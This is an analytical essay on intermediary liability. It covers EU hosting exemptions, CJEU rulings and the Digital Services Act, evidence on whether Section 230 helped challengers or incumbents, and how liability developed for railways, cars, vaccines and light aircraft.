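The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) was mainly meant to help online businesses trade across borders. Its preamble identifies differences between national liability rules as an obstacle to that trade. The directive required member states to protect three activities that the DMCA also covers:

- Conduit (Article 12) means carrying data or providing internet access. The provider is not liable if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents.
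- Caching (Article 13) is subject to much the same removal rule as in the DMCA.
- Hosting (Article 14) means storing material that users supply. The host is not liable if it does not know that the material is illegal, or if it removes the material promptly after finding out.

Article 15 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on these services to monitor what they carry or store, though a service can still choose to monitor.

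Kenneth Zeran would have had a better chance under Article 14, because AOL's protection would have depended on how quickly it acted on his complaints. As under the DMCA, "red flag" knowledge is enough to end the protection in claims for damages. But the directive's rule extends beyond copyright to defamation, trade marks and many other kinds of claim. The directive prescribed no form of complaint and gave uploaders no right to have their material restored.

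The exemption also left a lot to national law. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) points out that Article 14 did not make anyone liable, so a victim who defeated the exemption still needed a valid claim under some other law. A national court could order a host to stop or prevent an infringement even if the host owed no damages. Governments could also set takedown procedures and require hosts to take reasonable care to detect certain kinds of illegal activity. In 2017 Germany required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million, although lawyers disputed whether the directive allowed this.

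The review clause, Article 21, required the European Commission to report on the directive by July 2003 and every two years after that. The reports had to cover search engines and links, takedown procedures, and who should be liable after a removal. But the exemption would remain in force even if nobody acted on a report. In its first report, in November 2003, the Commission proposed no changes, and it did not propose a general replacement for the liability articles until December 2020.

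### Neutral and active hosts

The Court of Justice of the European Union made most of the adjustments before then. It interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the individual cases. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton and other trade mark owners objected that Google sold their brand names as advertising keywords, including to sellers of imitations. The Court held that Google could use the hosting exemption if its role was neutral. Charging for the advertisements did not make Google an active participant, but helping to write them or choose the keywords might.

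The Court took this test from the directive's preamble, which describes the exempt activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". That passage is about transmitting data and storing it temporarily, so it fits conduits and caches better than hosts. Niilo Jääskinen, the advocate general in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), made this objection, but the judges kept the test. They held that eBay would lose the exemption for offers that it had promoted or whose presentation it had optimised. Even a neutral marketplace would lose it if it ignored facts that should have alerted a careful business to the illegality.

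Article 15 limited what courts could order. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a Belgian music rights society could not make the social network Netlog filter all its users' uploads indefinitely at Netlog's expense. A court can still order a narrower search. In a 2019 case about a post that insulted an Austrian politician, the Court held that courts could order Facebook to find and remove identical posts, as well as posts with essentially the same message if Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. Digital rights campaigners quoted in EUbusiness' *CJEU ruling on fighting defamation online could open the door* feared the ruling would lead to upload filters.

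In 2021, the Court held that YouTube did not gain the specific knowledge that would end its protection merely by automatically indexing and recommending videos or by using software to detect infringing ones. By then the exemption had been adapted to search advertising, online marketplaces and social networks, none of which the directive mentions by name.

### The copyright exception

Record companies complained that YouTube paid them less than subscription services did because it could host their music without a licence. The EU responded with Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, which removed the hosting exemption for copyright claims against some services. It applies to services that mainly exist to give the public access to large numbers of works uploaded by users, and that organise and promote those works for profit. It excludes online marketplaces and non-profit encyclopaedias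 such as Wikipedia.

A service covered by Article 17 needs permission from copyright owners. Without it, the service is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show that it:

- made its best efforts to get permission
- made its best efforts to keep out works that owners had identified in advance
- removed infringing material promptly after a complaint and tried to stop it from reappearing.

A service that has been available in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million only has to seek permission and act on complaints. If it has more than five million visitors a month, it must also try to keep removed works from reappearing.

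Article 17 makes hosts do much of the searching for infringing material that *Viacom* left to copyright owners, so a large video site in Europe now needs something like Content ID for legal as well as business reasons. Poland challenged the article as a threat to free expression, but in 2022 the Court upheld it on the condition that filters can adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. EFF, which considers upload filters error-prone, objected that the Court acknowledged the danger to free expression but did not ban them.

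### The Digital Services Act

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. Its Articles 4 to 6 replace the directive's three exemptions, and Article 8 replaces the ban on general monitoring duties. The hosting rule has one new exception, which prevents a marketplace from using the exemption against consumer-law claims if it leads an average customer to believe that it is the seller or controls the seller. Article 7 adds that a service does not lose its protection solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. In 1996, Section 230 had already addressed the risk that moderating content would expose a service to liability.

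The larger change was a set of duties that accumulate from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Examples of duties |
|---|---|
| All intermediaries | Provide a contact point and explain how they moderate content |
| Hosts | Accept complaints about illegal content and give reasons for removals |
| Online platforms | Handle appeals, label advertisements and explain how recommendations work |
| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers data |

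Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from most of the platform duties, unless they reach the 45 million user threshold. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Legislators had several reasons to add duties instead of removing the exemption. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) says the exemption gave new services the legal certainty to grow. That claim is hard to test, since many of the largest services that grew under the exemption were American. A stronger reason is that liability is mostly a matter of national law. Removing the exemption would have exposed each host to 27 sets of rules about its users' posts, just when the Commission wanted to stop more countries from passing laws like Germany's.

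The threat of damages would also have encouraged the excessive removals that the judges in *Zeran* feared, whereas the DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to appeal. Duties can also cover harms for which nobody could sue, such as those caused by a recommendation system that promotes lawful posts about self-harm. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, of €120 million, on the social network X. It penalized X for misleading verification badges and for not being transparent enough about advertising and data, without having to decide whether X was liable for any user's post.

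Size probably mattered too, because a small forum could not afford the audits that a regulator can demand of Facebook. But this does not explain why the exemption had to stay the same for everyone, since Article 17 had already varied it by a service's age and turnover.

### Russmedia

The directive never covered questions governed by data protection law, and this exclusion had little effect on hosts until *Russmedia* in December 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), an unidentified person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace in 2018 claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. The advertisement included her phone number and photographs of her. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because Russmedia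 was only a host.

The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for the personal data in the advertisement, and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. Before publishing, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements.

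Lawyers disagree about how far the CJEU's Russmedia decision departs from earlier law. *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025), on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, describes a break with long-standing decisions on hosting. *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, presents the decision as a combination of principles the Court had already established. The e-Commerce Directive excludes questions covered by data protection law, but under Article 2(4) of the GDPR, the regulation does not prejudice the directive's rules on intermediary liability. The Court resolved this conflict in favour of the GDPR.

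The ruling matters well beyond marketplaces if courts apply it broadly, because almost any post about an identifiable person contains personal data. A victim of defamation could then bring a data protection claim and get around the hosting exemption. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, warned that the Court was demanding comprehensive monitoring of online communication. Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) went further and declared in its headline that nobody could now legally run a platform for user content in the EU.

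Techdirt overstates the holding, since the duty to check before publication concerns sensitive data in marketplace advertisements. Even so, a marketplace would have to examine every advertisement to find the ones that contain sensitive data, which is difficult to reconcile with the purpose of Article 15. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) leaves open how much of the safe harbour remains, because the judgment can be read broadly or narrowly.

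### Ranking as control

In June 2026 the Court narrowed the exemption in another way. A French decree let the authorities stop navigation apps from passing on drivers' reports of certain roadside police checks. Coyote System, which runs such an app, challenged the decree and argued that it was only hosting its users' reports.

The Court answered that a host qualifies for the exemption only if it has neither knowledge of the material nor control over it. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), these conditions are independent, so a company can lose the exemption through control alone, even if no employee sees the material. A company has control if its algorithm goes beyond categorising and indexing information and determines how, in what order and under what conditions the information appears. A company that loses the exemption this way also loses the protection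 of the ban on general monitoring duties.

This reasoning could cover most social media feeds. The law firm De Bandt notes in *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* that the algorithm must serve the interests of the provider or its service. Commercial feeds usually meet this condition. FitzGerald (2026) concludes in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the ruling, taken at face value, "eviscerates" Europe's equivalent of Section 230. Schmon (2026) objects in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* that nobody had understood control so broadly before. The 2021 YouTube decision supports this objection, although its passage on recommendations concerned knowledge rather than control.

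A month later, the Court ruled on a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator had imposed on Google over YouTube videos promoting gambling. Google had reviewed the creator's channel before agreeing to share advertising revenue. According to the press release, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), a company that reviews a channel's main theme and its most popular or newest videos for this purpose gains specific knowledge of their essential content, so it cannot claim to be a neutral intermediary. The Italian court must still decide whether Google could reasonably have been unaware of the gambling videos.

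National courts have begun to apply the new test. In September 2026, judges in Frankfurt held that Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking gave it control over fake advertisements that impersonated Finanzfluss, a German personal finance channel. Meta lost its hosting protection and faces a fine of up to €250,000 per advertisement (Rijo, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, 2026).

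These judgments interpret the 2000 directive, but the DSA's liability rules are nearly identical, so Baneke and colleagues expect them to apply there too. They also see a conflict between the neutrality a platform needs to keep the exemption and the DSA's requirement that the largest platforms understand and reduce the risks their services create. Article 7 eases this conflict by protecting good-faith efforts to comply with the law, but it would not protect ranking that a platform does to sell advertising.

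The best argument for limiting *Coyote* is that the DSA defines online platforms as a type of hosting service and regulates their recommendation systems. Legislators must therefore have thought that a service could rank posts and still be a host. The Court could accept this argument in a future case, but EFF fears that the Commission will write the recent rulings into legislation first.

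## Did internet shields protect incumbents or help challengers?

Europe's hosting exemption did not produce a European company like Google or Facebook. Lefouili and Madio (2022) report in *The economics of platform liability* that seven of the world's ten biggest companies in 2019 worked in digital markets, five of them American and two Chinese. Some scholars credit American liability law with much of the American lead. Others disagree about whether that law now protects the leading companies from newcomers or leaves them open to competition.

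### Did law make Silicon Valley?

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) argues that universities and venture capital, the usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success, explain why the region outgrew other parts of the United States, but not why no other country produced a rival. In the 1990s Congress and the courts reduced internet companies' liability for what their users posted, and they left privacy largely unregulated. Chander thinks they did this deliberately to promote the industry, while European and Asian governments worried more about the people and businesses that the new services might harm.

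Investors are central to the argument. Chander imagines a venture capital firm in 2005 looking at a start-up that lets people share text, photos and videos. It has millions of users but is losing money. If copyright owners can sue the start-up over uploads, or if it has to vet posts as a publisher would, a hundred-million-dollar investment could go to plaintiffs and their lawyers. Investors could even become defendants. Record companies sued the backers of Napster, a music-sharing service. The backers settled in 2006 and 2007 for a nine-figure total, according to Lerner and Rafert's *Lost in the Clouds* (2015). Universal later sued Veoh's investors too.

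Chander's most vivid examples from abroad concern copyright. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal, and a Japanese computer science professor advised students to publish their software in other countries. These examples are good evidence that law affected where companies operated, but they provide little evidence about Section 230, which does not cover copyright. Chander, whose research Google helped fund, accepts that the American rules might not work elsewhere and that the innovation harmed other people.

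### Who gains more from the shield?

The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Want to Kill Facebook and Google* that Section 230 matters most to companies that do not exist yet. It lets a start-up launch without a large moderation staff or legal fund, and learn what its users want before paying to moderate what they post. Microsoft, Netscape, Yahoo, AOL and MySpace all lost dominant positions on the internet, often to rivals they had not expected. Goldman thinks Google and Facebook will probably lose theirs to a company with a radically different technology or way of operating, if that company survives its early lawsuits.

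Litigation costs make it plausible that the shields helped challengers. The Cato Institute estimates that a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end a case at the start, usually costs $15,000 to $40,000 and can cost $80,000. A case that continues can cost hundreds of thousands. The National Taxpayers Union's *How Section 230's Liability Shield Enables Commerce Online* cites an estimate that the average small technology start-up has a budget of about $55,000 a month. Even a quick win could therefore use up most of a month's budget, and a longer case could put the company out of business even if it had done nothing wrong.

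Critics argue that liability shields save the largest platforms the most money. The subsidy grows with the amount of material a company hosts, so a platform with a billion users avoids far more claims than one with a few thousand.

Both sides can be right, because one is measuring total savings and the other savings per user. Suppose that without a shield, every host would spend $500,000 a year on lawyers and basic moderation, plus 20 cents per user on damages and further checks. A start-up with 100,000 users would spend $520,000, or $5.20 per user. A platform with a billion users would spend $200.5 million, or about 20 cents per user. The shield therefore saves the large platform almost 400 times as much money in total, but it saves the start-up about 26 times as much per user. Without the shield, the start-up would also have to find the money before it had much revenue.

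The shield's effect may also have changed over time. Lefouili and Madio suggest that lenient rules helped today's platforms grow until they could afford to comply with strict ones. These platforms have also collected years of data for training moderation software. If legislators now imposed the same strict rules on everyone, newcomers would have neither advantage. Incumbents could therefore benefit from the shield's removal as well as from having had it. Lighter duties for small companies, like those in the EU's recent laws, would reduce the benefit incumbents get from its removal.

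Section 230 began as help for an incumbent. Techdirt's *Is Section 230 Just For Start-ups?* points out that Prodigy, whose defeat in court prompted the law, was created by Sears and IBM, two of the largest American companies of the time. The law then helped the competitors that overtook Prodigy.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, doubt that liability would hurt small firms. They cite a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins of hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, when US liability law was changing quickly. Ringleb and Wiggins found that greater liability risk increased the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20%. But this increase could reflect attempts to evade liability. A large company that fears lawsuits has a reason to leave dangerous work to small firms that could not pay a large judgment, and those firms would count as new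 entrants.

Spier and Van Loo have better evidence that liability need not stop innovation. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers spent more on research as liability risk rose from low to moderate levels, and less only when it was high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer new patents on medical devices, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits had been buying safer equipment. Something similar may have happened online, where the threat of copyright claims created customers for Audible Magic's matching software. But in a later study, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over medical implants reduced patenting by implant makers, so the effect depends on the industry and on who gets sued.

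### What happened to investment

Lerner and Rafert come closest to testing whether legal protection attracts capital. They studied an August 2008 appeals court ruling about Cablevision, a cable company that planned to record television programmes for its customers on its own servers. Film and television companies said this infringed their copyrights, and a trial judge agreed, but the Second Circuit reversed the decision. Investors took the ruling as good news for cloud computing, in which companies store and process customers' files remotely. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over two days.

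The ruling did not apply in Europe, so Lerner and Rafert used the EU as a comparison group. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one place with the change in another, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. They also compared France and Germany, where courts had ruled against similar recording services, with the other EU countries. The table shows average quarterly venture capital investment in cloud companies.

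| Place and court ruling | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Cablevision | $131.0 million | $184.7 million |
| EU, Cablevision | $7.0 million | $8.9 million |
| France, ruling against Wizzgo | none | $0.45 million |
| Other EU countries, same periods | $5.9 million | $9.8 million |
| Germany, rulings on Shift.tv and Save.tv | none | $0.30 million |
| Other EU countries, same periods | $3.5 million | $8.2 million |

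After the Cablevision ruling, investment in cloud companies rose by 41% in the US and 27% in the EU. Lerner and Rafert estimate that the ruling brought US cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years.

The averages suggest a smaller effect. If US investment had also grown by 27%, it would have been about $18 million a quarter lower, or $180 million over the ten quarters. The higher estimates come from regressions that measure cloud computing's share of venture investment in information technology. Those estimates exceed the total increase in US cloud investment, about $540 million, so they imply that investment would have fallen without the ruling. That is possible, since the financial crisis deepened a month after it, but the crisis also makes it harder to assume that American and European investment would have moved together.

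The European half of the study is much weaker. Neither France nor Germany had any recorded venture investment in cloud companies before the rulings, so it could not have fallen. It rose slightly, but less than elsewhere in the EU. CCIA's *Study Links EU Risks To Lower Venture Capital Investment* (2012) described this as a decline relative to the rest of the EU.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, helped fund this research. Its members included Google and Microsoft when Lerner published an early version, according to IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). The research studied a ruling about who infringes copyright, which is different from a safe harbour for hosts. It supports the general idea that investors respond to legal risk, but it does not estimate the value of Section 230 or the DMCA.

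Surveys provide a different kind of evidence, a record of what investors expect to do under a stricter law. In 2011 opponents of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill to strengthen copyright enforcement, circulated a lobbying packet from Protect Innovation that listed Lerner's paper beside a survey of early-stage investors by the consultancy Booz & Company. But investors have a reason to exaggerate when their answers may influence a bill, and they do not have to act on what they say.

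The Cato Institute cites a 2019 comparison by Mike Masnick of Techdirt, which found that 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, against just under 8% of digital music start-ups. Cato attributes the gap to the stronger protection that Section 230 gives social media than the DMCA gives music. But social networks also depend on the DMCA when their users upload copyrighted material, and many music services need expensive licences for songs that they supply themselves. Because the two industries have different costs, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the shield.

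FOSTA, the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, should be a better test because it narrowed the shield on a known date. Cato says that some sex-related platforms shut down, but it gives no count. Closures would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many similar sites opened. Craigslist could drop its personal advertisements and keep its other listings, while a site that offered only such advertisements had no other business. This suggests that losing a shield for one kind of content is hardest on specialised companies, which are often small.

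### What the models predict

Economic models of platform liability mostly examine who uses a platform, and they have less to tell about how many platforms there will be.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a social network that sells advertisers access to its users. The network first sets its price and decides how hard to look for harmful advertisers. Advertisers, who know whether they are harmful, then decide whether to join, and the network blocks the harmful ones it detects. Harmed users can sue both the advertiser and the network.

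Suppose an honest advertiser gains $8 from each contact with a user, while a fraudulent one gains $10 and does $14 of harm. The fraudsters are a minority and have no money to pay damages. The network charges $8, the most that honest advertisers will pay. Without liability, it earns as much from a fraudster as from an honest advertiser, so it has no reason to look for fraudsters. If it has to pay the full $14, it loses $6 on each fraudulent contact, which gives it a reason to look for them.

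A liable network may even search too hard for fraudsters. Economists count the fraudster's $10 as a gain, so each fraudulent contact costs society $4, but the network would spend up to $6 to prevent it. Making the network pay $12 instead of $14 would give it the right incentive. In other cases, fraudsters must pay some damages themselves, so they will pay less for access than honest advertisers. The network can then exclude them by raising its price, even if it cannot detect them. If fraudsters can pay for all the harm they do, there is no need to make the network liable.

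Hua and Spier also consider two competing platforms and find that the best level of liability may be lower than for a monopoly. But they fix the number of platforms in advance, so their model cannot predict whether liability would keep new ones out.

*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models entry, but only by sellers on a single marketplace. The marketplace chooses its commission and how carefully to screen out illegal copies of new products. Innovators decide whether a product is worth developing, and buyers decide whether to join. Liability makes the marketplace screen more carefully. An innovator then faces fewer copies and earns more from each buyer, but prices rise and some buyers leave.

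If the innovator's profit per buyer rises by 20% and the number of buyers falls by 10%, total profit rises by 8% and more innovators enter. If the number of buyers instead falls by 25%, total profit falls by 10% and fewer innovators enter. The marketplace may also raise or lower its commission in response to liability, which can strengthen or weaken either result.

Economists rely on less formal reasoning about entry by new platforms. Lefouili and Madio expect uniform strict rules to raise the cost of entry, but they note that small platforms have an advantage in being more likely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay damages). Even so, a small platform has to pay its lawyers, and its investors can lose their whole investment.

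### Europe had a shield too

From 2000, EU law gave a European video site roughly the same protection from copyright damages that the DMCA gave YouTube. The American advantage was larger for defamation and other harms, because Section 230 protected a host even after it received a complaint. The American shield also came earlier and left less to local courts. The comparison is therefore between a strong shield and a weaker one, and cannot show what would have happened without a shield. Chander calls Europe's liability rules relatively strict, but when he contrasts Europe with Asia, he names only copyright and privacy as having "hobbled Internet startups" in Europe.

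American companies also won in Europe, where Section 230 did not apply. Google and Facebook faced the same EU directive as their local rivals. Section 230 could have helped them there only indirectly, by letting them grow at home first and enter Europe with money and a finished product.

But American start-ups had other reasons to grow faster at home. The United States was a large market with one main language, while a European start-up had to expand into other countries, usually with different languages, to reach the same number of people. A large home market matters especially for services with network effects, which become more useful as more people join.

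The gap in venture capital was even larger. In Lerner and Rafert's data, American cloud companies received almost 19 times as much as European ones in the ten quarters before the Cablevision ruling. Lerner and Rafert may have missed some European companies in their search. Fear of lawsuits could also explain part of the gap, but before the ruling, investors in American cloud companies feared copyright lawsuits too.

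Dailymotion, a video site in Paris, had a shield against copyright damages, as YouTube did, but it had no owner as large as Google. Both sites opened in 2005, and French courts eventually confirmed that Dailymotion qualified as a host. Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006 and could pay for its servers and lawyers while it lost money. In 2013, the French government opposed Yahoo's plan to buy most of Dailymotion.

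Asia is also a difficult case for Chander's thesis. Alibaba and Tencent became two of the world's largest companies in China, where the government holds platforms responsible for what users post. But China also blocked many of their American competitors, which could also explain their success. South Korea did not block those competitors, and Chander counts its liability rules among the strict ones, yet the Korean company Naver stayed ahead of Google in the country's search market for years. Evidently, a large internet company could emerge without a permissive liability rule.

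### Which firms gained

Section 230 probably made it cheaper to start a service that hosts other people's material, especially while the law was unsettled and one lawsuit could use up a start-up's money. Evidence on litigation costs supports this better than the investment studies do. But the shield cannot explain which of these services won, because it protected MySpace and Yahoo as well as Facebook and Google. Network effects and access to capital explain that better.

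The shield also did not stop incumbents from buying challengers. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and Google had already bought YouTube. A shield may have helped these companies start, but their success strengthened the incumbents. TikTok did break into the American market under Section 230, more than twenty years after Congress passed it, though it had money from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Repealing the shield for everyone at once would probably hurt small hosts more than Google or Meta, which is a reason to take Goldman's warning seriously even if the shield did not determine which companies succeeded.

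### Which business designs gained

The evidence that shields influenced business design is stronger, because a shield changes what is profitable to host. In an example from Spier and Van Loo, a post earns the platform $10, is worth $15 to its users and does $40 of harm to other people, which leaves society $15 worse off. A platform with immunity would keep the post because it earns $10, but a platform liable for the full $40 would remove it.

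Full liability can instead lead a platform to remove posts whose benefits exceed their harm. If the same post earned $30, its benefits would exceed its harm by $5, but a platform that owed $40 would still remove it. Spier and Van Loo would set damages at $25, the $40 harm minus the $15 benefit to users. The platform would then remove the post if it earned $10 and keep it if it earned $30. Courts would struggle to measure these benefits, particularly for speech, but immunity sets damages at zero in every case.

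One real example is Pornhub. A studio called GirlsDoPorn lied to young women about where it would distribute sex videos of them, then posted the videos on Pornhub, where its channel had more than 600 million views. Victims asked Pornhub to take the videos down, but it left them up, presumably because it expected Section 230 to protect it. A court awarded 22 of the women $12.8 million against the studio, which had already filed for bankruptcy.

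YouTube handles copyright and defamation differently. It built Content ID for copyright claims, which could lead to the loss of its safe harbour. It has no filter on that scale for defamation, where Section 230 protects it even after a complaint. Part of the reason is technical, since software can match a song to a reference file but cannot determine whether an accusation is true. Still, the company invested more in prevention where its legal risk was greater.

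Lefouili and Madio expect stricter liability to lead marketplaces to sell more goods themselves, because they can inspect their own stock, and social networks to rely more on subscriptions than on advertising. A marketplace that sold more of its own goods might be safer but would also have more power over independent sellers.

The European experience suggests that established platforms did not need full immunity to host users' posts. American platforms ran much the same services in Europe as at home, even though European law could remove their protection once they knew about illegal content. But they had developed those services under the stronger American shield, and a start-up might have found the European rule harder to live with.

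Helping challengers would not necessarily make these services safer. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models regulation that reduces a dominant platform's competitive advantage. In the model, some users leave the dominant platform. The platforms then differentiate their content more, and the dominant one shows its remaining users more harmful material.

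## What happened where liability was settled late or left to courts?

Nuclear power and online services both got liability shields when they were young, so we cannot tell from their histories how such industries develop without one. Either might have grown just as fast under ordinary law, with leading firms just as large. Railways, cars and software are useful comparisons because judges made most of their liability rules. Vaccine and light-aircraft makers are useful because Congress shielded them only after decades in business and a wave of lawsuits. These industries also differ from nuclear power and the internet in other ways, so they are better for ruling out simple claims about shields than for measuring a shield's effect.

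### Railways

The historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that American judges had themselves shielded early industry from liability. On his account, summarised in Open Casebook's *Tort law as industrial subsidy?*, they replaced an older, stricter standard with negligence, which made farmers and workers bear much of the cost of economic growth. For example, a railway whose sparks burned down a barn would once have paid even if it had been careful, but under negligence the farmer bore the loss unless the railway had been careless.

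*The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin, 2002) reports that Schwartz, a law professor, read every nineteenth-century tort opinion of the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California, and later read those of South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. He found little sign of an earlier rule of strict liability that judges could have abandoned. The courts applied negligence firmly to industry, seldom threw out a case because the victim had also been careless, and often expected more than ordinary care from railways that carried passengers.

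Railway workers fared much worse. In *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), an engine driver lost a hand because another employee had left a switch in the wrong position. The Massachusetts court held that the driver's wages already covered such risks. Employees across the country lost cases because a fellow worker had caused the accident or because they had supposedly accepted the danger by taking the job.

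Rabin thinks Schwartz mostly read the record correctly, but points out that court opinions omit claims that nobody brought because the law gave them no chance. Open Casebook adds that there were remarkably few injury suits of any kind before the negligence rule, so judges had little liability to take away. Horwitz's subsidy therefore looks real for injuries to employees and doubtful for most others. It was also reversible, since according to the history magazine American Heritage, state legislatures began to abolish the doctrines that blocked injured employees' suits after decades of popular anger at the railways. In 1908 Congress ended the fellow-worker defence for railways that crossed state lines.

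### Cars

At the start of the twentieth century, someone hurt by a defective car could usually sue only the dealer, because courts required a contract between the victim and the defendant. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. It had sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with MacPherson. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick still owed a duty of care to the people who would foreseeably use its cars. Other states adopted the rule one by one, and Massachusetts did not until 1946.

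The American car industry kept growing, from about 1.5 million cars built in 1916 to about 4.5 million in 1929. It also became concentrated. The number of carmakers fell from about 250 in 1908 to 44 in 1929, when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler made some 80% of the cars. Mass production explains the concentration better than liability law does, since small firms could not match the price of a Ford. An industry can evidently come to be dominated by a few firms without a special liability shield, so the dominance of Google and Facebook is not in itself evidence that Section 230 caused it.

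However, early carmakers faced far less than full liability. Most of the cost of accidents fell on drivers and their insurers, and MacPherson's rule required proof that the manufacturer had been careless. In 1968, when the industry had been mature for decades, a federal appeals court first held that a carmaker had to take reasonable care to design a car that protects people in a crash.

### How strict did product liability become?

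Courts extended manufacturers' liability fastest after 1960. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) traces the change to mass production, which left buyers unable to judge how a product was made. In the 1960s courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and in 1965 an influential summary of American tort law adopted the rule. Sellers could no longer avoid this liability by contract. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's Supreme Court held a car dealer strictly liable even though its sales contract limited what it owed.

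Scholars disagree about how far the change went. According to Rabin, George Priest thought courts had moved to "absolute liability", while Schwartz thought the main change was that negligence law now covered people and places that older rules had exempted. The way courts now treat product defects mostly supports Schwartz. Strict liability applies to an item that left the factory different from its design, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. If the design itself is dangerous, most courts weigh its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. Schwartz also found that the expansion levelled off in the mid-1980s, as judges became more conservative and states passed limits on damages.

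Critics still consider the expansion a disaster. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in a technology policy newsletter, blames it for soaring insurance prices, closed public services and the departure of vaccine makers from the US market. Some of these complaints have a basis, but the essay does not separate the effect of liability from that of regulation or the wider economy in the same years. The effect of liability can be examined more closely in vaccines and light aircraft, because Congress intervened in both cases.

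### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, three American companies made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents filed nine lawsuits over it between 1978 and 1981, and were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two companies withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which combined a shield with a no-fault fund. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The rate, set in 1997, is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person must first bring a claim against the government in a special federal process, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise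 the claimant has to prove causation. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death.

A claimant who rejects the outcome can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Manufacturers remain liable for errors in production. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, this law collects the money before anyone is hurt and sets no ceiling on total payments. But because every manufacturer pays the same tax per disease, making a safer vaccine does not lower a company's tax.

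By the early 2020s, American children got their vaccines against these three diseases from Sanofi, GSK and a joint venture between Sanofi and Merck. The shield probably helped keep the last supplier from leaving, but it did not restore a market with many suppliers. Vaccines are expensive to develop and license, and the government buys about half of all children's doses at negotiated prices, so the market might have shrunk to a few firms even without lawsuits.

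### Light aircraft

American companies shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. Between 1976 and 1986, the industry's annual spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million to $210 million. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston aircraft in 1986, and its chairman later said unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason.

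The lawsuits were costly even when the manufacturer won. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) cites a study by the manufacturer Beech of 203 crashes that federal agencies had investigated. The investigators attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect, but Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against a manufacturer over accidents more than 18 years after it delivers an aircraft. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The limit covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not in scheduled service. It does not protect a manufacturer that hid a danger from regulators, and people on the ground can still sue. Rodriguez attributes the law's wide support partly to the Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft design and maintenance, which made a defect seem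 unlikely to stay hidden for 18 years. Pilots, the people most likely to die in a crash, also overwhelmingly supported it.

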